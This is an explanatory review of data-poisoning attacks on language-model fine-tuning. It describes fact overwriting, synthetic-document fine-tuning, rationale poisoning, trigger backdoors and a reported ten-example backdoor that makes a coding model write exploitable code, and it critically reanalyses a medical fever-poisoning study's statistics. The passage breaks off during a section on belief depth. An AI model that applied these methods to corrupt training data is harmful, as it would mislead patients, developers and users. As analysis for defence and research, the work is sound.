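# Data poisoning of fine-tuning datasets for language models: which strategies change what a model answers

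## What poisoned fine-tuning data are and what they can change

Data poisoning means adding or altering training examples to change what a trained model does. Language models, the systems behind chatbots, are trained in stages. In pre-training, a developer trains the model to predict text from a vast general collection. In fine-tuning, someone (often a different organisation) trains it further on a much smaller dataset, for example to answer medical questions or write code in a house style. Either stage can be poisoned, but each bad example has more weight in a small dataset. A hundred bad examples make up 5% of a dataset of two thousand.

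### How fine-tuning changes an answer

A fine-tuning example usually consists of a prompt and the response that the developer wants. Software splits both into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the tokens so far, a language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and its weights, the millions or billions of numbers inside it, determine those probabilities. Fine-tuning adjusts the weights so that the wanted response becomes more probable. It does this by lowering a quantity called the next-token loss. For a prompt *x* and a response made of the tokens *y*₁ to *y*_T, the loss is

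L(θ) = − Σₜ log p_θ( yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁ ), summed over t = 1, …, T

where θ stands for the weights and p_θ( … ) is the probability that the model gives to the next token of the response, once it has the prompt and the earlier part of the response in front of it. The training program averages this over a batch of examples, shifts θ slightly in the direction that lowers the average, and repeats.

The sum includes only the response tokens. The prompt provides context, but developers usually leave its tokens out of the loss because they want the model to learn to answer questions rather than write them. When the training text is a plain document with no prompt, the loss normally includes every token.

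Suppose a model gives the correct answer letter a probability of 0.90 and a particular wrong letter 0.02. A training example with the correct letter adds −ln 0.90, or about 0.11, to the loss, while a false example with the wrong letter adds −ln 0.02, or about 3.9. Training raises the score of the example's letter in proportion to one minus its probability, so the false example has nearly ten times the effect (0.98 against 0.10). The formula doesn't depend on whether the answer is true, so with enough repetition, training will raise the probability of the wrong letter after that exact question. Only experiments can show whether the model will also get a reworded version of the question, or a related question, wrong.

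Many people who fine-tune on modest hardware use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves each original weight matrix unchanged and learns a correction to it, expressed as the product of two thin matrices. Training minimizes the same loss but adjusts far fewer values. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a rank-8 correction has about 65,000 adjustable values instead of 16.8 million.

### What the attacker controls, and what the attacker wants

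Researchers generally assume that the attacker has limited abilities. In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023) assumed an attacker who can place 50 to 500 examples in a much larger pool but has no access to the model's weights. They separated two cases by how carefully the victim checks the data. In a dirty-label attack, the poisoned examples may contain anything, which suits a victim who takes in user data automatically. In a clean-label attack, the response in every poisoned example has to be correct, so the examples get past a human checker, and they still work if the victim relabels them.

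Poisoned examples can get into a fine-tuning dataset in several ways. Wan and colleagues pointed to Google's FLAN-PaLM, whose developers combined more than a thousand open datasets, to OpenAI's use of prompts that customers had typed into its website, and to Super-NaturalInstructions, an academic collection that invites submissions from anyone. An attacker can also publish a whole dataset and wait for people to download it. *Thought-Transfer*, by Chaudhari, Rathbun and colleagues (2026), studied this route using reasoning datasets, which are collections of problems with step-by-step solutions that people download to make their own models better at mathematics or science. The paper listed monthly downloads for some of the popular ones on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models and data.

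| Dataset | Publisher | Examples | Downloads per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenThoughts-114k | Open Thoughts | 228,000 | 76,000 |
| OpenR1-Math-220k | Open R1 | 450,000 | 14,000 |
| OpenMathReasoning | Nvidia | 5.7 million | 12,000 |
| Bespoke-Stratos-17k | Bespoke | 17,000 | 7,000 |
| Medical-O1-SFT | FreedomAI | 90,000 | 6,000 |
| s1K | Simple Scaling | 1,000 | 2,000 |

These figures overstate the number of models trained on the data, because not every download leads to a training run and automated jobs can fetch the same files repeatedly. They are still good evidence that training on strangers' data is more than a fringe practice, though they give no reason to think that any of these six datasets is poisoned. Such data is also slow to check, since a single worked solution often runs to thousands of tokens.

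Hospitals are a third source. In *Silent Sabotage During Fine-Tuning*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026) note that a hospital rarely has enough clinical text to pre-train a model, so fine-tuning on a small dataset is the natural choice. They add that hospital data tend to contain errors anyway. But they concede that most public medical services rely on large private databases, which their owners can curate. This narrows the threat, and the exposed party is more likely to be a small research group that fine-tunes on whatever data it can get.

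In most of this work, the attacker wants a wrong answer on one subject and normal behaviour on everything else. The normal behaviour matters as much as the wrong answer, because a developer who sees a model fail on every subject will discard it. In the work of Chaudhari and colleagues, the attacker also wants the poisoned dataset to raise the victim's scores on standard tests, so that people have a reason to adopt the dataset. The planted behaviour can also be promotion of a product, a refusal to help, or a security hole in generated code, rather than a factual error.

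### One question, poisoned in different ways

Xie and colleagues published one of their poisoned examples, which is simple enough to illustrate all the main strategies. The question asks for the most typical fever pattern in typhoid and offers continued, remittent, intermittent and undulant fever. The correct answer is continued fever, in which the temperature stays high and varies little over the day. The poisoned answer is remittent fever, in which the temperature swings widely without returning to normal. The published example pairs the wrong answer with a false explanation. The other versions below are illustrations based on the same question.

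The crudest attack, fact overwriting, keeps the question and swaps the answer, so the training example is the question followed by "remittent fever". The loss covers only the few tokens of the answer, and the example contains no explanation of how remittent fever would fit with other facts about typhoid, such as what the bacterium does or how a doctor would read a temperature chart.

Another approach, synthetic document fine-tuning, uses training examples that contain no question. A language model writes a large number of texts (a page from a nursing manual, a case report, a travel-health leaflet) that all treat remittent fever as the characteristic sign of typhoid. The claim appears in many wordings and settings, usually as accepted fact rather than as something to argue for. Every token of every document counts towards the loss.

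In rationale poisoning, the training example gives the wrong answer together with a reason for it. In one published case, the wrong answer is that a fever is remittent, when the right answer is continued fever, and there are three versions of the reason. The shortest is roughly that bacterial toxins disrupt the body's temperature control and cause large fluctuations. A longer version includes the name of the bacterium and a figure for the daily temperature swing. The longest acknowledges continued fever as the traditional view but adds the claim that modern research has overturned it. All three read like a textbook, so a reviewer who does not know the right answer would find little to object to.

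Reasoning-only poisoning keeps the correct answer, "continued fever", but changes the reasoning that leads to it. The reasoning might include a false claim about the body, or it might be sound but include something extra, such as a recommendation for a particular brand of thermometer. Chaudhari and colleagues use the second method to influence what the model says on topics outside the training questions. For example, they alter the reasoning in chemistry problems to bias the model's recommendations about online privacy. Comparing final answers with an answer key won't catch any of these examples. Xie and colleagues used only wrong answers, but they mention that pairing false reasoning with correct answers might make their attack harder to detect.

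An attacker can tie any of these to a trigger, a feature of the input that switches the planted behaviour on. The link between trigger and behaviour is called a backdoor. The model would then normally answer "continued fever", and answer "remittent fever" only when the question mentions, say, a certain clinic. Xie and colleagues consider backdoors comparatively easy to find because the trigger is often an odd string of characters that recurs in the data. That is true of many published attacks, but Wan and colleagues used ordinary names such as "James Bond". When the trigger is a strange phrase with no established meaning for the model, training adds a link where none existed, whereas making the model wrong about typhoid in general requires overriding what it learned in pre-training.

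### Neighbouring problems

A model can come to give the wrong answer about typhoid for reasons that have nothing to do with poisoned fine-tuning data.

Someone who holds the model file can use methods that find the weights most involved in recalling one fact and edit them directly. This involves no false training example, so inspecting the dataset will not reveal the change. An attacker who can reach the data but not the model can poison the data instead.

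Many medical systems also use retrieval-augmented generation, in which the software retrieves passages from a database and gives them to the model before it answers. An attacker who plants a false article in that database can make a model that was never poisoned answer "remittent fever". This doesn't change the model's weights, so deleting the article removes the error. Xie and colleagues suggest a private or hand-curated database as the defence. A falsehood learned through fine-tuning is harder to remove, because deleting the bad example doesn't change a model that has already trained on it.

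Poisoning during pre-training is closer to the subject, since it works through the same next-token loss as fine-tuning. Xie and colleagues cite an experiment by Alber and colleagues in which false medical text replaced 0.001% of a large pre-training collection. The resulting model made more medical mistakes, but its scores on common medical tests did not change. Poisoning at this stage takes far more resources than poisoning fine-tuning data, because even 0.001% of such a collection is a lot of text and most researchers can't train a model from scratch.

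Catastrophic forgetting is the easiest of these to confuse with poisoning, because it also happens during fine-tuning. As the weights change to fit new material, a model can lose earlier knowledge even when every example is correct. A model that lost the typhoid fact this way would not lean towards remittent fever in particular, but the two kinds of damage look alike on an accuracy chart. An experimenter who compares a poisoned model only with the original will count some forgetting as poisoning. It is fairer to compare the poisoned model with one that was fine-tuned in the same way on only clean data.

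### Measuring an attack

Experimenters measure target accuracy, the share of questions on the attacked subject that the model answers correctly, and off-target accuracy, the same share for all other questions. A successful attack lowers target accuracy and leaves off-target accuracy nearly unchanged.

Overall accuracy is a poor guide to whether a model has been poisoned, because the targeted questions are usually a small part of the test. In the medical experiment behind the typhoid example, questions that mention fever make up 5.3% of the test set. If accuracy on those questions fell by 20 percentage points and nothing else changed, overall accuracy would drop by about one point, which most developers would attribute to chance.

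Accuracy also does not record which wrong answer the model gives. Attack success rate does: it is the share of test prompts on which the model does what the attacker wanted. Chaudhari and colleagues formalise it with a scoring function *f* that returns 1 if a response shows the planted behaviour and 0 if it does not. In their example the prompt asks how to secure a home wifi network, and *f* returns 1 if the response recommends NordVPN, a commercial privacy service. Over *n* test prompts with responses *r*₁ to *r*ₙ,

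attack success rate = (1/n) Σᵢ fᵢ(rᵢ), summed over i = 1, …, n

Target accuracy can fall even when an attack fails. For example, a model that answers "undulant fever" to the typhoid question lowers target accuracy, but the attacker wanted "remittent". Success rates also need a baseline, since an unpoisoned model will sometimes recommend NordVPN.

### Where the idea comes from

Two papers from 2023 shaped much of the later work, though the models they tested were far weaker than current ones. Wan and colleagues fine-tuned versions of Google's T5 model with 770 million to 11 billion parameters (weights). In their main experiment, they used ten datasets of about 500 examples each and spread between 20 and 400 poisoned examples over five of them. The poisoned examples linked the name "James Bond" to positive labels. In the dirty-label version, these were hostile sentences that contained the name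 but were labelled positive. The researchers then inserted the name into negative texts from thirteen tasks not used in training. The models with 3 and 11 billion parameters labelled nearly all of these texts positive, with no loss of accuracy on ordinary inputs. About 100 poisoned examples, roughly 2% of the data, were enough for a consistent effect. With that number, the 3-billion-parameter model mislabelled these texts more than twice as often as the smallest model. In a second attack, also with about 100 poisoned examples, a trigger phrase made models produce useless output, often a single letter, when asked to translate or summarise.

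Those results concern a trigger, and they provide little evidence about whether a hundred examples could make a model wrong about typhoid. In *On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning*, Shu and colleagues (2023) poisoned models without a trigger. They used a language model to write fluent responses that either worked a brand name into the answer or declined a harmless request with a plausible excuse, and the fine-tuned models picked up both habits. These habits changed how the models answered, but the study left open what it takes to replace a fact a model has learned.

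In July 2026, Katie Paxton-Fear, a cybersecurity lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University who also works for the software-security company Semgrep, demonstrated a much cheaper attack. According to Digital Trends, which drew on reporting by The Register, she first fine-tuned an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) to swap JavaScript coding conventions even when explicitly told not to. She then added a backdoor, and after ten poisoned examples the model reliably wrote code with a flaw that lets an outsider run commands on the victim's machine. The work took about an hour and cost less than $100, and larger models were easier to compromise than smaller ones.

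The figure of ten needs careful interpretation because the Digital Trends account does not name the model, describe a trigger or mention any clean data alongside the ten examples. Paxton-Fear also ran the fine-tuning herself, which put her in a much stronger position than someone who slips ten examples into a pool of thousands. Her demonstration better fits an attack in which someone fine-tunes a model privately and offers the tampered copy for download. Semgrep, in *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain Problem* (2026), treats that attack and poisoned training data as separate ways to plant a backdoor. The company says there is no public evidence that anyone has deliberately poisoned a widely used open model, but it also says there is no reliable way to check, so the lack of known cases is weak reassurance.

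## A direct comparison of wrong answers with and without reasons

Xie and colleagues, the source of the typhoid example above, tested wrong answers with and without reasons on the same model and subject. Wrong answers alone left the model as good at fever questions as before. Wrong answers with short false explanations lowered its accuracy by about 8 percentage points. They concluded that the explanations caused the drop. That may be right, but the two experiments differed in much more than the explanations, and the test had only 183 fever questions.

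### The model, the test and the target

The main model was Qwen3-4B-Base, a freely downloadable model with 4 billion parameters that had not been trained to follow instructions. The questions came from the simplified Chinese version of MedQA, a public collection of medical board exam questions. Each question has five options, so guessing would score 20% on average. This version has 24,700 questions for training and 3,426 for testing.

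Xie and colleagues selected the target questions by searching for the Chinese word for fever anywhere in a question, including its answer options. This gave 1,591 training questions (6.4%) and 183 test questions (5.3%). They acknowledge that this filter is crude. It includes a question about surgery if the patient happens to have a fever, and it misses a question about an infection if the word never appears. False beliefs about fever would therefore affect only some of the 183 target test questions, and would also affect some of the other 3,243.

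Each fine-tuning run used LoRA and went through its dataset three times. In the test, the model had to give its chosen letter before any reasoning, and the software took that letter as the answer. A false explanation in the training data could therefore change an answer only by changing the weights. The software sampled each answer at random from the model's more likely options, so the same model could score slightly differently if tested twice.

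### Wrong answers alone

For fact overwriting, the researchers took 125 fever questions from MedQA and corrupted them in four ways. The simplest replaced the correct option with a random wrong one. For the other three, a second language model (OpenAI's o4-mini) rewrote the question, swapping its diseases, symptoms or organs for others of the same kind to try to make the original answer false. The researchers mixed each set of 125 with 2,000 correct examples that did not mention fever.

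| Training data | Target accuracy (%) | Off-target accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (untouched model) | 79.8 | 82.1 |
| Swapped answers | 79.8 | 80.8 |
| Swapped diseases | 81.4 | 81.5 |
| Swapped symptoms | 80.3 | 81.4 |
| Swapped organs | 82.0 | 81.5 |

Target accuracy did not fall in any of the four runs. The largest rise, 2.2 points, comes to four questions. Xie and colleagues attribute the small rises to randomness and to correct medical knowledge that survived in the altered questions. The second explanation limits what the three entity swaps can show, because swapping one organ for another doesn't always make an answer wrong, and some of the "poison" was probably true. The run with swapped answers is a cleaner test, and in that run the model got 146 of the 183 questions right both before and after.

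### Wrong answers with reasons

To create the examples for rationale poisoning, the researchers had another language model, GLM-4.6, write new four-option questions about fever, each with a wrong answer and an explanation supporting it. For the clean examples, GLM-4.6 answered and explained ordinary MedQA questions, and the researchers kept only the responses with the right answer.

The researchers produced all of this at three reasoning depths because their early trials had suggested that depth affects catastrophic forgetting. Shallow explanations had a few direct steps, deep ones had many detailed steps, and normal ones had no set length. To measure the effect of depth on forgetting, they first fine-tuned the model on 1,300 correct non-fever examples at each depth, with no poison.

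| Correct explanations | Average length (Chinese characters) | Target accuracy (%) | Off-target accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untouched model) | – | 79.8 | 82.1 |
| Shallow | 38.6 | 79.2 | 81.1 |
| Normal | 298.5 | 75.4 | 78.6 |
| Deep | 1,975.8 | 68.9 | 73.2 |

The deep explanations lowered the model's score on fever questions by 10.9 points, a larger drop than the main poisoning attack caused, even though the data contained no wrong answers. Xie and colleagues suggest that deeper explanations add more medical material, which displaces more of what the model knew, and that very long texts also disrupt how a small model answers. They used shallow explanations in the main experiments because those did the least harm.

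The main attack combined 125 poisoned examples with 1,300 correct non-fever ones. Accuracy fell from 79.8 to 71.6% on fever questions, the target, and from 82.1 to 78.9% on other questions. The drops were similar when compared with a model trained on the 1,300 correct shallow examples alone, at 7.6 points on fever questions and 2.2 points on others.

### Correct examples about fever

According to the paper's abstract, the attack works as long as the dataset contains no correct examples on the target subject. This would severely restrict the attack in practice, since almost any general medical dataset has some correct material on fever. The researchers tested this condition by replacing some of the 1,300 correct examples with correct ones about fever and keeping the 125 poisoned examples.

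| Correct fever examples among the 1,300 | Target accuracy (%) | Off-target accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 71.6 | 78.9 |
| 50 | 70.5 | 78.7 |
| 100 | 72.7 | 80.0 |
| 150 | 74.3 | 80.3 |
| 200 | 73.8 | 80.5 |
| 400 | 75.4 | 80.0 |

The results don't support the abstract's condition. Target accuracy was lowest with 50 correct fever examples in the data. With 400, more than three times the number of false ones, it was still 4.4 points below the untouched model's. Correct examples seem to weaken the attack gradually, as the body of the paper also says. Xie and colleagues say they generated only 300 correct fever examples at each depth and do not explain where the other 100 in the last row came from.

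### Poison count and poison share

The researchers then varied the number of poisoned and correct examples. The shares in this table, and the drops relative to the untouched model, are calculated from the researchers' counts and scores.

| Poison count | Correct examples | Poison share (%) | Target accuracy (%) | Off-target accuracy (%) | Fall on target (points) | Fall off target (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
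| 63 | 1,300 | 4.6 | 77.6 | 80.0 | 2.2 | 2.1 |
| 125 | 1,300 | 8.8 | 71.6 | 78.9 | 8.2 | 3.2 |
| 250 | 1,300 | 16.1 | 73.2 | 74.2 | 6.6 | 7.9 |
| 500 | 1,300 | 27.8 | 66.1 | 71.1 | 13.7 | 11.0 |
| 63 | 650 | 8.8 | 77.1 | 78.3 | 2.7 | 3.8 |
| 125 | 2,600 | 4.6 | 78.7 | 80.8 | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| 250 | 2,600 | 8.8 | 72.7 | 76.7 | 7.1 | 5.4 |

Xie and colleagues interpret these results as evidence that the attack needs both a minimum number and a minimum share of poisoned examples. With 63 poisoned examples, the effect was small even when they made up 8.8% of the data. With 125, the effect almost disappeared when the researchers doubled the clean data, and it returned when they doubled the poisoned examples too. They contrast this with earlier findings on backdoors, where a roughly constant number of poisoned examples was enough regardless of the dataset's size.

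The larger clean set also differed in content, because the researchers ran short of shallow examples and added ones with normal explanations to reach 2,600. Training on 1,300 normal examples alone had lowered target accuracy to 75.4%, but a mixture that included normal examples and 125 poisoned ones scored 78.7%. It's hard to see why the poisoned mixture should do better, unless scores vary by a few points from run to run or the shallow examples somehow reversed the drop.

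The last two columns also weaken the claim that the attack is selective. Only the run with 125 poisoned and 1,300 correct examples shows a wide gap between them. With 250 poisoned examples and the same clean data, the model lost more on questions unrelated to fever. Poison that teaches a model to answer badly in general would produce similar numbers.

### A second subject and a smaller model

The researchers repeated the attack on inflammation, a bigger target with 577 test questions, which they identified by a single Chinese character. GLM-4.6 kept writing the same inflammation questions, so they had a newer version, GLM-4.7, write wrong answers and supporting explanations for existing MedQA questions on the subject instead.

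| Poison count | Correct examples | Target accuracy, inflammation (%) | Off-target accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched model | – | 87.0 | 80.9 |
| 63 | 1,300 | 84.2 | 79.8 |
| 125 | 1,300 | 84.2 | 79.2 |
| 250 | 1,300 | 80.6 | 77.4 |
| 500 | 1,300 | 78.5 | 74.9 |

Here 125 poisoned examples lowered the target score by 2.8 points, about a third of the loss on fever, and 250 lowered it by 6.4. Xie and colleagues attribute the difference to the model's higher starting score on inflammation, which they take to mean the model had more correct knowledge to overturn. The new source of questions could explain the difference just as well.

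Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a smaller model from the same family, did not react to the fever attack at all.

| Poison count | Correct examples | Target accuracy, fever (%) | Off-target accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched model | – | 65.6 | 62.1 |
| 125 | 1,300 | 66.1 | 63.4 |
| 250 | 1,300 | 66.1 | 62.6 |
| 500 | 1,300 | 65.6 | 61.8 |

The paper's explanation is that the smaller model had too little medical knowledge to corrupt, and that it gained enough from the correct examples to offset the harm. But the model scored 65.6% on five-option questions, far above the 20% expected from guessing, so its accuracy could have fallen a long way. The second part of the explanation is plausible, but the paper doesn't report training this model on the 1,300 correct examples alone, which would have tested it.

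### Poisoning against forgetting

Xie and colleagues also asked whether an attacker would do better to rely on forgetting. They generated 2,000 new correct examples, this time with normal explanations and only one per question, and trained the larger model on them with and without poisoned fever examples. These runs used a different pair of graphics cards, and the researchers measured the untouched model again.

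| Poison count | Correct examples | Target accuracy, fever (%) | Off-target accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched model | – | 77.6 | 80.2 |
| 0 | 2,000 | 73.2 | 72.7 |
| 55 | 2,000 | 71.0 | 73.6 |
| 115 | 2,000 | 68.9 | 70.7 |

The 2,000 correct examples lowered fever accuracy by 4.4 points, and 115 poisoned ones lowered it by a further 4.3. The researchers conclude that poison is more than 17 times as efficient. This comparison overstates the poison's advantage, because none of the 2,000 correct examples concerned fever, and they lowered accuracy more, by 7.5 points, on the subjects they did cover.

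The researchers also describe the poison's effect on other subjects as indistinguishable from randomness. Accuracy on those subjects fell by 2.0 points when they added the 115 examples. If a 2-point change over 3,243 questions is random, a 4.3-point change over 183 questions, or eight answers, could easily be random too.

### The proposed mechanism

Xie and colleagues call fact overwriting "spot-to-spot" poisoning. They propose that a wrong answer with no explanation affects only the link between one question and one answer, while a false explanation corrupts a reasoning pathway that many other questions depend on. They didn't look inside the model, so this hypothesis can be judged only by the test scores and evidence from elsewhere.

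One possibility is that training on a bare wrong answer changes the answer to that question and hardly anything else. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, offer some support. They trained eight models on plain false statements, such as one that names Berlin as the capital of France, with 1,000 statements per fact. When asked directly, the models preferred the false capital in 95.8 to 100% of cases. The researchers then tested the same knowledge with a guessing game, in which a model answers seven yes-or-no questions about groups of cities and a fixed rule turns the answers into a choice of capital. The game produced the false capital only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than after matching training on true statements. So most, but not all, of the change stayed close to the wording of the false statement.

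That result also limits what the fever experiment can show about overwriting facts. Repeating one falsehood a thousand times changed the direct answer almost completely, whereas the fever dataset had 125 altered questions, mostly on different facts, and the test asked about facts not among them. Xie and colleagues do not report whether the model got the 125 altered questions wrong after training, so we can't tell whether it learned the wrong answers and kept them separate from its other knowledge, or barely learned them at all.

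There is also some evidence that a plain falsehood can spread to a model's explanations. *Layer of Truth* (2025) found that models trained further on false facts produced fluent reasons for them. One model explained that helium has atomic number 4 because it has four protons in its nucleus. This evidence is limited because the test started from the false premise, and a model that accepts the premise needs only school chemistry to supply that reason.

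The hypothesis also depends on false explanations containing claims that matter for other questions. The one in the typhoid example does, because if bacterial toxins caused large swings in temperature, other bacterial infections would presumably cause them too. If the hypothesis is right, the new errors should be concentrated in questions where such a claim matters, and the model should tend to choose the option that the false claim supports. The paper reports only accuracy, so it can't show either pattern. It leaves an analysis of the mistakes to future work, along with defences such as checking explanations against a medical database.

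Finally, an explanation has to be able to affect an answer that comes before it. Suppose the training examples used the same order as the test, with the letter first. For a question *q*, an answer letter *a* and an explanation made of the tokens *r*₁ to *r*_T, the next-token loss then splits into two parts:

L(θ) = − log p_θ( a | q ) − Σₜ log p_θ( rₜ | q, a, r₁, …, rₜ₋₁ ), summed over t = 1, …, T

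The first term is what fact overwriting trains on. The explanation adds only the second term, which trains the model to write the explanation given the letter. This could make the wrong letter more likely on new questions only because both tasks use the same weights, and that effect is not guaranteed.

Studies of correct explanations have had mixed results. *Rethinking Synthetic Rationale Supervision for Disease Prediction* (2026) found that models predicted disease less well after training on explanations followed by labels than after training on labels alone. The loss disappeared when the same text came after the label, so in that study an explanation placed after the answer had little effect on the answer. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) considers cases where an explanation after the label does improve a model, and lists three possible causes: the explanation's content,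 its agreement with the label, and the length of the added text. The pathway hypothesis requires the content to be the cause, but the fever experiment can't separate the effect of content from that of length.

### Differences between the two experiments

A fair test of the reasons would change only the reasons. The two fever experiments differed in all of these respects:

| | Fact overwriting | Rationale poisoning |
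|---|---|---|
| Source of the poisoned questions | MedQA | Written by GLM-4.6 |
| Options per poisoned question | 5 | 4 |
| Connection with fever | The word appears somewhere | The question is about fever |
| Correct examples | 2,000 | 1,300 |
| Explanations in the correct examples | None described | Short ones |
| Poison share | 5.9% | 8.8% |

The connection with fever may be the most important of these. A MedQA question in which fever is a minor detail teaches the model little about fever, whether its answer is right or wrong. GLM-4.6 wrote its questions specifically about fever, so their false answers could have done more damage even without explanations.

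The correct examples were also less varied in the rationale experiment. Xie and colleagues generated five responses to each MedQA question to limit forgetting, so the 1,300 correct examples may cover as few as 260 questions. The 2,000 in the fact-overwriting experiment could all be different. A wider range of correct medical examples might protect a model better.

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, strengthened some triggered attacks by adding clean examples, so extra clean data doesn't always work against the attacker.

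The difference in poison share is easier to assess. Rationale poisoning lowered the score by 8.2 points at a share of 8.8%, but by only 1.1 points when adding 2,600 correct examples reduced the share to 4.6%. The fact-overwriting runs used a share of 5.9%. Linear interpolation between the two rationale results gives an expected loss of a little over 3 points at that share, or about six questions. This estimate is rough because both results are noisy, but it means that rationale poisoning might also have looked like a failure under the conditions in which fact overwriting failed.

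The forgetting experiment is a better match, although the researchers designed it for another purpose. It used 115 poisoned examples among 2,000 correct ones, close to the 125 among 2,000 used for fact overwriting, and the poison lowered the score by 4.3 points compared with clean training. So when the amounts of data are similar, the advantage of rationale poisoning is roughly half the headline figure. Even in this comparison, the questions come from different sources and the explanations are longer.

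The poisoned questions in the inflammation runs came from MedQA, as in the fact-overwriting experiment, which removes another of the differences. With the main attack's mixture of 125 poisoned and 1,300 correct examples, the loss was only 2.8 points. There was no fact-overwriting run on inflammation to compare it with.

### How much of the difference could be chance

On 183 questions, the fall from 79.8 to 71.6% means 131 correct answers instead of 146. The usual way to judge such a difference is to compare it with its standard error, which measures how far the difference would typically stray by chance. If the two test runs count as independent samples, the standard error is

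√( 0.798 × 0.202 / 183 + 0.716 × 0.284 / 183 ) ≈ 0.045

or 4.5 percentage points. The 8.2-point fall is about 1.8 times that, just short of the conventional threshold of 1.96. Against the model trained only on correct examples, the fall of 7.6 points is 1.7 standard errors.

This calculation is probably too harsh, because both models answered the same questions. A paired test, which looks only at the questions where the two models differ, is more suitable. Let *b* be the number of questions that went from right to wrong and *c* the number that went from wrong to right. Then *b* − *c* is 15, and the test statistic is

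z = (b − c) / √(b + c)

If no question went from wrong to right, z would be 3.9 and the result would be clear. If more than 58 questions changed, counting both directions, z would drop below 1.96. Xie and colleagues don't publish answers to individual questions, so nobody else can run this test.

Neither calculation covers the variation between training runs. Fine-tuning the same model twice on the same data usually gives slightly different results, for example because the examples come in a different order. The standard remedy is to repeat each run several times and report the spread, but the paper reports no repeats, random seeds or error margins. The three rounds of training it mentions are passes over the data within a single run. The only hint of the background variation is the untouched model's score, which was 79.8% on fever questions with one pair of graphics cards and 77.6% with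 another. On the other 3,243 questions, its score differed by 1.9 points, which is a large change without any training in between.

Still, chance is unlikely to explain everything. The table on correct fever examples contains six separate runs with 125 poisoned and 1,300 correct examples, and their target accuracies range from 70.5 to 75.4%. The four fact-overwriting runs range from 79.8 to 82.0%. The ranges don't overlap, and the averages are almost 8 points apart. One unlucky run could not have produced this pattern, although the six runs aren't independent because they share a test and much of their training data. The inflammation result is firmer than the fever result because its test is larger. With 250 poisoned examples, the fall of 6.4 points is about 3 standard errors.

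The figures don't establish that the poison damaged fever knowledge in particular. In the main run, the model lost 5.0 points more on fever questions than on the rest, with a standard error of about 4.6. For inflammation with 250 poisoned examples, the extra loss was 2.9 points, with a standard error of about 2.4. The main run's strongest effect statistically is the damage to other subjects, a loss of 3.2 points over 3,243 questions, which is more than 3 standard errors.

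### The missing control

The control that would settle the matter is simple to describe. Take the poisoned questions with their wrong answers, train one model on them with the false explanations and another without, and keep everything else the same. Two more models, trained on the same questions with correct answers, would show how much of any effect comes from the questions and the explanations as such. If A stands for target accuracy, the extra harm done by false reasons is

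( A_correct, with reasons − A_wrong, with reasons ) − ( A_correct, no reasons − A_wrong, no reasons )

No published study appears to have run this comparison, though several experiments come close. No one appears to have independently replicated the fever result yet.

*Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets* (2025) compared models trained on reasoning and answers with models trained on answers only, using the same questions and settings, but all the answers were correct.

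*Fine-Tuned Thoughts* (2025), a paper on monitoring industrial equipment, trained one model on answers alone and another on explanations paired with wrong answers. It didn't train a model on the wrong answers alone. Its explanations also didn't fit the wrong answers, whereas the fever explanations supported them.

In *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning*, Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026) fine-tuned a model with about a billion parameters on school mathematics problems. The corrupted training examples had wrong working with the right answer, right working with a wrong answer, or errors in both. Averaged over these types, the share of problems the model solved within two attempts fell from 43.61% with clean data to 13.80% when every example was corrupt. Every example included some working, so the study can't show the effect of wrong answers alone. The working also came before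 the answer, so a false step could lead directly to a false result, unlike in the fever test.

Medical models can learn bad answers from fine-tuning. In *Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models in Medicine*, Yang, Jin and colleagues (2024) trained four models to discourage COVID-19 vaccination, recommend dangerous drug combinations and order unnecessary scans. For every task and every model, the attacks succeeded more often as the share of poisoned examples grew. But each attack repeats one kind of bad advice many times, as the false capitals did, which is easier to learn than a general weakness on questions about fever.

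Even the matched comparison would not show whether the content of the false reasons matters. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* suggests two further controls to test this: an empty sentence of the same length after the answer, and an explanation borrowed from a different question. It found no study that had used either control with the answer placed first. If borrowed or empty explanations did as much damage as false ones, that would be evidence against the pathway hypothesis.

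With accuracy near 80%, a test also needs roughly 1,700 questions per model to have a good chance of detecting a 4-point difference between independent samples, and around 450 for an 8-point difference. The 183 fever questions are far too few for either. The 577 inflammation questions would be enough for the 8-point difference, and the researchers already have poisoned examples for that subject, so they would only need to delete the explanations.

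## Replacing a fact through many texts that assert it

The failed attempt to overwrite facts used 125 wrong answers about fever, most of them about different facts. By contrast, a model trained on one false claim repeated thousands of times may repeat the claim, use it in other work, and argue for it when challenged.

The most detailed evidence comes from safety research, not from work on attacks. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) planted false facts in models because controlling what a model treats as true would help researchers study and test it. Their main method was synthetic document fine-tuning, adapted from an earlier version by Anthropic researchers.

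### Building a world around a false claim

The method starts with several paragraphs describing a world in which the claim is true, including background, supporting reasons and consequences. One false claim was that cakes should bake at 450 °F (the usual figure is 350 °F), and one training text said the higher temperature gives a dark crust and a quick, even rise. The description also answers questions that the claim alone leaves open, such as whether a year on Earth would still last as long if gravity weakened with the cube of distance instead of the square.

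A language model then lists types of document that might mention the claim, such as news articles, textbooks and academic papers. It generates ideas for specific documents of each type, writes the documents, then critiques and revises each one. For each fact, the researchers produced 40,000 documents averaging about 500 tokens, or 20 million tokens in total. This cost about $80 per fact with one small commercial model and $16 with another.

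They mixed the 40,000 documents with 40,000 ordinary web pages and started each synthetic document with a short tag that they excluded from the loss. Without these two measures, the trained model tended to bring up the false fact in unrelated conversations. They used LoRA to fine-tune Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, an open-weight chat model from Meta, for one pass over the whole mixture.

Half of the training documents were therefore false, and all the false ones supported the same claim. Someone who slips a few hundred examples into another organisation's dataset has far less control over the training data. The experiments show what false text can do to a model under favourable conditions, but not how little of it an attacker needs.

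### Belief depth and its three tests

A model can repeat a planted fact without using it for anything else. Slocum and colleagues therefore measured belief depth, which is how closely the fact behaves like one the model learned in pre-training. They tested the fact's generality, robustness and internal representation.

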